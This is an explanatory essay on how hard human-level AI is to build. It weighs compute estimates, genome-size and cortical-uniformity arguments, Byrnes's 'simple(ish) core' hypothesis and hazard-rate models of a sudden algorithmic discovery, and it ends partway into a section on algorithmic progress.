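# How hard is human-level AI to build? Arguments for a low and a high difficulty threshold

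## What the difficulty threshold is

Human-level AI means a computer system that can do the intellectual work people do, including learning new kinds of work without help. The difficulty threshold is the minimum combination of ideas, computation and data needed to build one. Researchers disagree widely about how high it is. Some think the necessary hardware already exists and the missing piece is an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for a computer), perhaps a fairly simple one. Others think human-level AI needs far more computation than anyone now has, or depends on biological details that nobody knows how to extract from a brain.

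The threshold has to be a combination of ingredients because they can partly replace one another. A developer with a better idea can use less computation, and enormous computing power can sometimes make up for not having the idea. People who disagree about the difficulty may therefore be thinking of different ingredients. Someone who says human-level AI requires few resources may mean that the finished system would run on a desktop computer, while someone who objects may be thinking of the decades of research needed to find out what to run.

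### Discovery, training and running

Discovery cost is the research needed to find an algorithm that works. Training cost is the total computation needed to bring a system from its starting state to human level. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the system performs well. Run cost is the computation per second needed to operate the finished system at human speed.

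Chess shows how far apart these costs can lie. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a perfect player in a few lines: consider every legal move, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, and work backwards to see which first move leads to the best result. The program is short and any competent programmer could write it. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives a thousand multiplied by itself 40 times, which is a one followed by 120 zeros. At one line of play per microsecond, Shannon reckoned, the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its opening move. (His own inputs actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years, which hardly helps.)

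Shannon used knowledge of chess to reduce the computation needed. His practical program looks only a few moves ahead and then scores the position with a formula that gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The program no longer plays perfectly, but a real machine can run it.

A program can also need little computing power to run and still be very hard to find. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) restricted how many positions a much later chess program, Stockfish 8, could examine. He then had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs to see how fast its strength fell. He estimated that it would reach Kasparov's level on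 an ordinary desktop machine from 1994. He did not run it on such a machine, and he left the memory at modern size, which may overstate what the old hardware could do. Still, he estimated that better algorithms brought a gain of two to three orders of magnitude, far more than his estimated error. So the hardware needed to beat Kasparov was probably on sale three years before Deep Blue did it, and the missing part was the program, a situation known as a hardware overhang.

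Sometimes the right idea removes the need to search. Shannon described a rule that determines which player can win from any position in Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, lines the numbers up in columns and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Shannon thought chess probably has no such rule. Nobody knows how much of general intelligence is like Nim in this respect, and much of the case for a low threshold depends on the answer.

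Discovery cost is the hardest of these to quantify because it partly consists of new ideas. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, Nielsen retells a story about a debate on AI in the 1980s. The mathematician Jack Schwartz said there that some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

Company accounts do show part of the cost, though. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three AI companies spent on computation for research and development with what they spent on the final training runs of the models they released. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies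 never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the computation itself is probably larger, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

Published figures for "training compute" usually leave out the exploration. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses the phrase for the final run alone, and adds that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. A company that copies a known recipe can in principle skip much of the exploration. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, so the evidence is thin. All of this computation goes into improving a kind of system that already works, so it gives little idea of how much would be needed to find a new kind.

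### Counting computation

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) also counts assignments, which store such a number, but the difference is too small to matter here.

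The computation needed to train a system is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, while the computing speed needed to run it is measured in FLOP/s, the number of those operations per second. The first is an amount and the second is a rate, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The numbers are large enough that people compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros. For a sense of scale, TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the world's most powerful computers, put the Chinese machine LineShine first in June at 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) it was still first in November. A high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 manages about 8×10¹³ FLOP/s.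 LineShine gets through about 2×10²³ FLOP in a day, and the card would need some 70 years for the same amount. (The comparison is rough, because the two figures assume different numerical precision.)

Training a system generally takes far more computation than running it, because training involves running it a great many times. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that trained on about 5 million games of Go. Once trained, a system can run on quite modest hardware. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a language model with 116.8 billion parameters, of which only about 5.1 billion are used for each token, a word or piece of a word. At one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, that is about 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. OpenAI also compressed most of the parameters to 4.25 bits each so that the whole model fits on a single graphics chip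 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Because memory can be the constraint, as it was there, Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s alone do not determine whether a machine can do a job.

Researchers disagree about how much more compute it takes to train an AI than to run it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) notes that raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of that engineer's work. He compares this with Holden Karnofsky's estimate, which he thinks extrapolates from language models, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap of about seven orders of magnitude. Until someone explains it, even a perfect estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level AI would leave the compute needed to train it highly uncertain.

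### The brain as evidence

The brain is the only system known to do everything human-level AI would have to do, so both sides appeal to it. Its neurons are cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to junctions called synapses, where it can release chemicals that affect whether the next neuron fires. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and, on Carlsmith's figures, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Learning happens partly through lasting changes at the synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses, but it doesn't include the spikes.

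Carlsmith compares using the brain as evidence to planning a bridge when the town has only one old bridge to study. The builder can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work. Similarly, Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, not the minimum needed. His best guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough if someone has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

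### Which human level?

These costs depend on what the system has to do. One bar is to match most professionals at tasks that someone has specified in advance and can mark. A much higher bar is to invent new science unaided. Byrnes uses the higher bar and imagines a system that does innovative science as well as John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century.

The choice of bar can move the threshold by many orders of magnitude. Chess was once a serious candidate. Shannon noted that people generally thought skilful play required "thinking", and he predicted that a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow the meaning of the word. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Byrnes quotes, observed in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a far smaller computation than an insect brain. Byrnes found this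 plausible after a rough check, since a superhuman chess network has perhaps 50 million parameters and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. If one parameter counts for about one synapse, which is a crude assumption, the chess network is about six orders of magnitude smaller than a human brain.

Science surely uses more of the brain than chess does, but Christiano thought it was unclear how much more. He could imagine a mind about as smart as a crow that would be better at science than people are, if it were designed for science from the start.

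An easier test does not always come with a lower compute estimate, however. In early 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers the Metaculus test much easier than his own bar, a machine that could do von Neumann's work, but he argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit for such a machine. The estimate for the easier test is therefore about three and a half orders of magnitude higher. The forecasters were predicting the systems that people will actually build, not the minimum compute required. As minimum requirements, the two figures could hardly both be right, because a machine that met Byrnes's bar could presumably pass the easier test too. Byrnes's tentative explanation is that a huge language model might pass the easier test by brute force,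 with no important new idea, whereas he is confident that the harder bar needs new ideas, and those ideas might also reduce the compute needed to run the system.

The definition at the start of this section is nearer to the high bar because it requires the system to learn new work unaided. It includes this requirement because a test made up of familiar tasks can entirely miss the ability to figure out how to do an unfamiliar one. Byrnes thought this ability was the important advantage people had over the AI of 2023.

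### What would move the threshold

Four considerations do most of the work in the dispute, and they bear on different costs.

| Consideration | Discovery cost | Training cost | Run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple algorithm for intelligence may exist | Lower: there is less to find | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Researchers may be able to read the brain's software | Lower: copying replaces some inventing | Lower, if the copy keeps what the brain has learned | Possibly higher, if the copy includes needless detail |
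| Human-level AI may need much more computation | Higher: each experiment costs more | Higher | Higher, if the finished system is large too |
| Biology may hide complexity | Higher for anyone copying the brain | Higher, if the system must reproduce it | Higher, if the system must reproduce it |

A simple algorithm gets no credit in the last two columns because it can still be slow, as Shannon's perfect chess player shows. Reading the brain's software could even make the finished system slower. Byrnes compares a faithful simulation of neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. This gives the right answer but takes many times more computation than multiplying the numbers directly.

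Hidden biological complexity matters most to people who want to copy the brain. A developer who builds something different might never need to reproduce it. But if neurons do much more computing than the simple models assume, that developer can no longer cite the brain as evidence that human-level intelligence can run on little compute.

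## Could general intelligence rest on a simple algorithm?

Some researchers think that a fairly short learning algorithm, given enough experience, could learn to do the whole range of human intellectual work. Much of their evidence comes from biology. The genome, the DNA that a person inherits, contains far less information than a full description of the brain it helps to build.

### The genome is too small to list the wiring

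DNA is a chain of units called base pairs. Each comes in one of four versions, so two bits are enough to record it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so recording it takes about 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a music CD.

A list of the brain's synapses would be far longer than the genome. It would have to include the name of every neuron that each neuron connects to, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the names alone take between 4×10¹⁵ and 4×10¹⁶ bits. Using 10¹⁶ as a round figure, the list is about 1.6 million times as long as the genome. In his appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen allows ten numbers to describe each connection and gets 7×10¹⁶ bits.

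The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Chance and learning supply the details the rules leave open.

Those rules could instead be compact recipes for ready-made circuits, each good at one job, rather than a description of a general learner. An experiment at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests this is possible. Researchers there wrote an algorithm that compresses a large amount of data, much as a genome might compress the plan of a circuit. The laboratory reports that, without further training, the result recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems and played video games such as *Space Invaders* reasonably well. So a small genome could hold quite a lot of built-in skill, and its size alone doesn't show how much the brain has to learn.

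Nielsen tries to narrow the figure by comparing people with chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows what share of this concerns the brain, so he assumes half. That leaves 125 million bits, as much information as 25 million words of English, or about 30 King James Bibles. He guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in these 125 million bits. But he admits that the key to intelligence could lie in what people share with chimpanzees, which this comparison leaves out.

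It is easier to see how long a program these figures allow if we convert them into lines of computer code, at 40 characters a line and eight bits a character.

| Description | Bits | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| A "really short" program, at Nielsen's upper limit | 3.2×10⁵ | 1,000 |
| Half the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees | 1.25×10⁸ | 390,000 |
| The whole human genome | 6.2×10⁹ | 19 million |
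| A list of the brain's synapses | about 10¹⁶ | about 30 trillion |

Few people would call a program of 19 million lines simple. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, so the brain's share must be smaller, though we can only guess by how much. The bound rules out a design as complicated as the adult brain's wiring, but the whole genome is still more than four orders of magnitude larger than a really short program.

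### A genome needs a cell to read it

The length of a program also depends on its language. Mathematicians define the Kolmogorov complexity of an output, K, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a fixed number c such that, for every output x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

Here c is the length of a program in A that can run programs written for B. Mathematicians usually ignore it because it stays the same however long the output gets. For the genome, c could be most of the total, because the "language" is a living cell. A gene lists the building blocks of a protein, and physics then folds the chain into a working shape without any extra DNA. The egg also comes with the machinery that reads the genes. Python has neither of these built in, so a programmer would have to supply both in code.

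The machinery that builds human brains also builds livers and the brains of mice, so it probably adds little that is specific to human intelligence. Because the laws of physics can be stated briefly, a program that simulated a fertilised egg molecule by molecule might be fairly short, apart from its description of the egg, but it would need far too much computation to be practical. A practical program would have to replace the chemistry with something that does the same job with far less computation, and nobody can say in advance how long that replacement would be.

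The neurobiologist Robin Hiesinger is more pessimistic about such replacements. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, he thinks a builder must include both growth and evolutionary selection to get anywhere close to human-like intelligence. If he is right, a builder can learn rather little from the length of the genome, because much of the useful structure appears only during growth.

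### One cortex, many jobs

The genome has room for thousands of unrelated mechanisms, but the cortex is a reason to expect fewer. This folded outer sheet of the brain handles vision, language, planning and much else. Jeff Hawkins studies its largest part, the neocortex. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he said the neocortex makes up about three quarters of the brain. He thinks it is one very repetitive circuit that applies the same algorithm to many different problems.

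This idea is called cortical uniformity. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, defends it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026. He accepts that most of the cortex has between three and six layers, that the shapes of the neurons vary, and that each area has its own systematic connections. But he expects that a researcher who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all of them. He compares the differences between areas to different settings of a single learning algorithm, such as how fast it learns.

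His evidence includes the gradual transition between three-layer and six-layer cortex. If the two ran unrelated algorithms, a smooth series of useful intermediates would be very surprising. A programmer can't gradually turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles while keeping it useful at every step. But changing the size or settings of a single learning algorithm can produce such a series.

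Some experimental evidence also supports the idea. Nielsen describes work from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area then developed a map of direction-sensitive cells like the one in the normal visual area, though messier. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. Nielsen calls the result astonishing but considers it only limited evidence, because the behavioural tests measured very crude vision.

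*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* points out that people with damage to the same area of the brain tend to lose the same abilities, sometimes strangely specific ones, and takes this as evidence of innate structure. I agree that it is, but the innate part could just be the connections. If the nerves from the eyes always arrive at the back of the cortex, a general learning algorithm there will learn to process vision in everybody, and an injury there will destroy what it has learned.

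Byrnes also claims that more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless until experience improves them. This would not make the algorithm simple, since, as he notes, the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch. The case for a simple algorithm also requires the cortex to be uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it is. The speaker in *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, expected to hear that the one-principle theory was a straw man, even though many published quotations seem to endorse it.

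### One brain design, farms and rockets

Humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes argues that none of these is straightforwardly connected to life on the African savannah, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The way the brain works must therefore be general enough to handle tasks that evolution never selected for.

Farming is the weakest of the examples. Hunter-gatherers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants, so the first farmers were extending familiar skills. More broadly, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that human learning is much more specialised to ancestral problems than to modern ones. The same essay suggests that human brains probably differ from those of other primates mainly in size. That would support the case for simplicity, because a larger version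 of an existing design would have been enough.

Another difficulty is that nobody builds a rocket without years of upbringing and other people's discoveries. Critics of Byrnes point out that no feral child has become a brilliant scientist. Byrnes answers that people can do more than copy what they find, since a group of children with no exposure to a grammatical language created Nicaraguan Sign Language among themselves. But CSHL reports that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks people have neural circuits primed for learning language, and children with such circuits might invent a grammar without being general learners. Rocketry is better evidence of generality because nobody can have evolved circuits for it.

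### An ideal learner on one line

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a simple theoretical model of a general learner. It acts in an unknown environment, receives observations and rewards, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible.

AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. For each possible action, it multiplies the future reward that each program predicts by that program's weight and adds up the results, assuming that its later choices will also be the best available. Then it takes the action with the highest total.

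The definition fits in a one-line equation, but no computer can run it. Finding all the programs that match the observations would require a method for telling whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Hutter also described a version that can run in principle, because it considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each one *t* steps. It takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps per decision. When *l* is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹.

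AIXI shows that generality need not be complicated by definition. But like Shannon's perfect chess player, it is easy to describe and useless in practice.

It also takes the rewards as given, and in the brain the rewards may be the complicated part. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel interviewed Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research. Marblestone's hunch is that evolution gave different brain areas many different training signals and switched them on at different stages of development. He compares this curriculum to "a lot of Python code".

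He uses a theory of Byrnes's to explain how this could work. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, have innate reactions and crude senses of their own. They might make a person flinch at a small dark thing skittering towards her. Part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learns to predict the flinch from other activity in the brain. Eventually the word "spider" can set off the reaction, even though no reaction to the word is innate. The learning algorithm could be quite simple and still depend on a large collection of innate signals.

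It's unclear how many of these signals a machine would need. Some concern the taste of salt or the company of friends, and an artificial scientist could perhaps do without those signals. Byrnes guesses that a few simulated blocks to stack and free use of the internet would be a good enough training environment, but he assumes that the programmer has already found the right learning algorithm and reward function.

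### Many parts, or one principle

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, went further and denied that intelligence rests on any single principle. In his "Society of Mind" theory, it comes from many simple and very different processes, which he called agents. Nielsen recounts that Minsky pointed to the brain's hundreds of distinct regions, many of which differ in structure and mental function. Psychologists have also found complicated behaviours in every human culture, from music and dance to pronouns and swear words, which suggests that a good deal of specialised machinery is innate.

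Nielsen argues that different structures could still follow from common principles, as the different motions of comets and planets all follow from gravity. That is possible, but the analogy shows only that variety doesn't rule out a common principle. Someone would still have to find the equivalent principle for intelligence, and the ferret experiments are only weak evidence that one exists.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson publishes and replies to a related complaint from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker thinks that search, pattern-matching and other mechanisms each deserve study, but that nothing useful comes of combining them into one quantity called intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this doesn't change his mind. He says that cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but an engineer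 learns nothing from this about how engines work.

In reply, Aaronson imagines someone in the nineteenth century who hears about a single device that plays music, lets you talk to friends, orders food and does difficult calculations. That person could reasonably doubt that one machine would do all this, but would be wrong. I think the computer is a good example of a general mechanism, but people had to write separate software for each of its tasks. A general learning algorithm would have to produce the equivalent of that software by itself.

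### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core"

In 2025 Byrnes combined several of these arguments into the hypothesis of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks that the cortex more or less runs a single learning algorithm, which starts from random settings, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers in each one do. Their simulations are toy models. Byrnes argues that with a correct and complete theory, someone could write a program that does everything the cortex does, including science. Nobody can write such a program, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

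Byrnes doesn't think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, have it. LLMs first learn by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of human text. He believes that almost all of their power comes from this imitation, which brings them quickly up to existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way past it. A brain-like system would be closer to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system has to start from nothing, but if it can reach human level, he expects it to keep improving beyond that level with little extra research.

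He also thinks the two kinds of system acquire skills differently. A person who wants to operate a new remote-controlled robot practises for a few hours. When Byrnes asks people who expect LLMs to reach human level how one would learn to run a restaurant, they tend to describe a development project that no human owner has ever needed, such as collecting the emails and files of successful restaurant owners or building a simulated restaurant for training. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He predicts that LLMs never will, whatever developers add to them, though he says he could be wrong and does not argue the point in detail.

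If the core exists, progress could be very abrupt. Once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, Byrnes expects developers to reach superintelligence within two years, on modest hardware, after zero to 30 person-years of further research. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects the new kind of system to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

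This argument depends heavily on the claim about imitation, which is open to challenge. Developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. A correct proof earns the reward even if no person has written it before, so human knowledge does not obviously limit what a model can learn this way. Byrnes has considered this kind of training and still expects it to fall short. His restaurant example is harder to answer, because no program can quickly check whether a business decision was right.

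### Has machine learning already found it?

Some researchers think the supposedly missing algorithm is already largely in use. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The methods behind LLMs can be explained in a few pages. A trained model has billions of parameters, but these correspond to an adult's synapses. The genome is better compared to the code that trains the model, which is far shorter.

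The neuroscientist O'Reilly seems to lean the same way. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) requires any adequate theory to approximate a general-purpose learning algorithm "known to scale to human-level intelligence". The wording suggests that the algorithm is already familiar and that the remaining work is to explain how neurons carry it out. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports that many scientists draw a similar lesson from artificial networks. If these networks produce humanlike output with drastically simplified neurons and training very unlike a child's upbringing, the biological details may not matter.

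Critics of Byrnes add that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, have matched its performance without clearly beating it. They infer that design matters less than scale. But these alternatives all learn from similar data in a similar way, so they could share a limit that a different approach would not have. Byrnes points out that the LSTM, an older design, has a visibly different curve from the transformer when performance is plotted against computation. He expects a new kind of algorithm to differ by much more.

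Another objection is that a simulation based on the correct theory of the cortex would still look unimpressive without years of suitable training, so the failure of today's simulations proves little. Byrnes conceded part of this and changed his wording to say that a correct theory "could" lead to a capable simulation if the programmer also got the training right. He remains extremely confident that no training would get the existing toy models to invent language and science.

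An intermediate possibility is that the cortex and the transformer both build general predictive models of the world, but LLMs lack some equivalent of the older brain regions underneath the cortex. Human-level AI might then be an LLM with some additions. This fits Marblestone's emphasis on rewards, and it would mean the missing ideas are not where Byrnes is looking.

### Short is not the same as easy to find

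Estimates of how short the algorithm might be are mostly intuition. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* guesses that the core human learning algorithm would fit into a handful of scientific papers, comparable to Einstein's 1905 papers, and its author calls this gut instinct. Nielsen doubts that anyone will find a program of under a thousand lines that implements AI, but he recommends that researchers act as though one exists, because optimists try more things and discover more. This is sensible research advice, but it isn't evidence that such a program exists.

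Even if the algorithm took only a thousand lines, or 320,000 bits, there would be about 10^96,000 possible programs to search. Researchers rely on theory, experiments and hints from the brain instead of trying programs one by one, so how hard the algorithm is to find depends on how good those guides are. Evolution found a design that fits in 775 megabytes, but we can't tell from its size how long the search had to be.

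Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has also argued from the small size of the genome, predicted in 2010 that people would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, meaning that they would write software to simulate all of its functions. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* ridiculed the reasoning at the time, and the decade passed without any such software. The genome's size puts a rough upper limit on how much information a description of the brain's design has to contain, but it doesn't limit how much research is needed to write that description.

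## How likely is a sudden algorithmic discovery?

If an efficient algorithm for human-level AI exists and would run on computers people already own, its discovery could come next year or a century from now. Algorithmic luck is the chance that someone discovers it well before steady progress would have led to it.

*We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* argues that only theory is missing, since there is already enough data and hardware, and programmers could code the algorithm once they knew it. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a startup could then build a superintelligence on off-the-shelf hardware. That figure assumes the discovery has been made, so it doesn't indicate how soon the discovery will come.

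### From a yearly chance to a chance per decade

The simplest model gives the discovery a fixed probability p in every year in which it has not yet happened. Statisticians call p a hazard rate. The probability that nobody makes the discovery in T years is (1 − p)^T, so the probability that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the chance of a discovery is 2% a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 18%. The chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

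| Hazard rate | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 2% a year | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% a year | 23% | 40% | 72% |

These figures assume that the algorithm exists. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, they should be halved, so 18% becomes 9%. A long search without success should lower the 50% itself. If people have searched for 40 years at a hazard rate of 2% a year, they had a 45% chance of finding nothing if the algorithm exists, and were certain to find nothing if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the 50% then falls to 31%.

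The odds also depend on how many ideas the discovery needs. If it needs three, each of which can be found only after the one before, and each has a hazard rate of 6% a year, the average wait is 50 years, the same as for a single idea at 2%. But the chance of finding all three within ten years is only about 2%, compared with 18% for the single idea. Once researchers have two of the ideas, the chance of finding the third is 6% a year, but an outsider may not notice that the odds have risen if nothing impressive has appeared.

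Byrnes's forecast of "probably 5 to 25 years" implies a rising rate of this kind. He doesn't say how probable the range is. If he gives an 80% chance to that range and 10% to each side, the hazard rate averages about 2% a year for the first five years and 10% a year for the next twenty.

### Researchers, chips and the price of a trial

AI researchers read the same papers and try similar things, so adding more of them raises the yearly chance of a discovery less than if they all searched independently. With independent searches, the chance would grow almost in proportion to the number of researchers. Ten thousand people, each with a one in 500,000 chance per year, would together have a 2% chance. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles used to test AI systems, has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards human-level AI by perhaps five to ten years, because it led companies to stop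 publishing their best research and LLMs drew attention away from everything else. If he is right, the enormous growth in the number of AI researchers has raised the chance of finding a different algorithm much less than proportionally.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves the number of researchers out of its model. The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the computing power available for experiments, E, and on a term A^(1−β), where A measures how good algorithms already are. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and the same experiments produce a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. The paper's main reasons for leaving out researchers are that doing so is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, so the model isn't evidence that more researchers wouldn't help.

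If experiments are the bottleneck, the price of a serious one matters a lot. In the debate over Byrnes's 2025 hypothesis, one commenter estimated that a training run of 3×10²³ FLOP, perhaps what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The commenter saw this as a reason to expect a new kind of AI even if LLMs stall, but didn't think it justified putting the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%, equivalent to a hazard rate of 2.8% a year.

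The $200,000 looks low for 2026. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes cites nanochat, a small language model that cost $73 to train for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about $3 per chip-hour. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 3×10²³ FLOP would take about 208,000 chip-hours and cost around $630,000. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the cost. The price may also fall more slowly than the commenter expected. Byrnes uses an Epoch AI figure of 30% more computation per dollar each year, which would bring $630,000 down to about $170,000 in five years.

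A well-funded university group could still afford this, though $10 million would buy only about 16 attempts. Another commenter objected that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time and still haven't found its core algorithm. The price history weakens this objection a little. If prices had always fallen at the same 30% rate, a run of this size would have cost about $120 million twenty years ago, so earlier researchers who had the right idea could hardly have tested it at full size. But cheaper hardware helps only researchers who have a promising theory to test.

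### Why hasn't anyone found a weak version?

The main objection to algorithmic luck, associated with Paul Christiano, is that valuable technologies usually start out as bad versions that people find useful, invest in and improve step by step. So if a far more powerful kind of AI were within reach, somebody would probably have built a weak form of it already and found a use for it. LLMs developed this way. The early ones wrote barely coherent paragraphs years before anyone could build a large business on them.

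Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: the "torpedo" baseball bat, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

The torpedo bat, which attracted wide attention in 2025, is thickest where the batter usually hits the ball. Professional teams had the money and a strong incentive to look for such an improvement, so the bat shows that people can overlook a simple idea for a very long time. But it is a small improvement to an existing bat and gives players no new ability. Wheeled suitcases fit Christiano's pattern because a clumsy version came first. The models of the 1970s had a strap for pulling and tended to tip over, and the upright kind with an extending handle followed in the late 1980s.

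Bitcoin fits Byrnes's argument better. It was a new combination of known methods, it ran on ordinary computers, and someone could probably have written it years earlier. However, it followed several less successful attempts at digital money, and it took years to become valuable.

A nuclear chain reaction is a fitting example of abrupt change, since it dies out below a critical size and sustains itself above it. But physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938 and had a working reactor four years later, so they didn't overlook the opportunity for long. Byrnes anticipates this reply and says that if a gap in nuclear physics held back chain reactions, a gap in our understanding of learning could be holding back AI. That is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the breakthrough could have come much earlier.

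He also gives examples from mathematics. Nobody has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples show that a short idea can take a long time to find. They are less helpful against Christiano, because half a proof has no commercial use, whereas a learning algorithm that is half right might be quite useful.

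Byrnes's best reply is that his kind of AI would look worthless until late in its development, because it would have to learn almost everything for itself, while LLMs already do much of what customers will pay for. A weak form might exist today in an obscure paper with toy results, which would explain why nobody has made money from it. But then the present would look much the same whether the discovery was close or impossible. The objection still justifies assuming a low chance of discovery in any given year, since Byrnes himself accepts that such breakthroughs are rare, but it doesn't justify assuming a chance of zero.

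### How fast algorithms improve without a breakthrough

A lucky discovery matters less if ordinary research would soon reach the same point. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At a rate of 3× a year, reaching that level takes a third as much computation as it did the year before.

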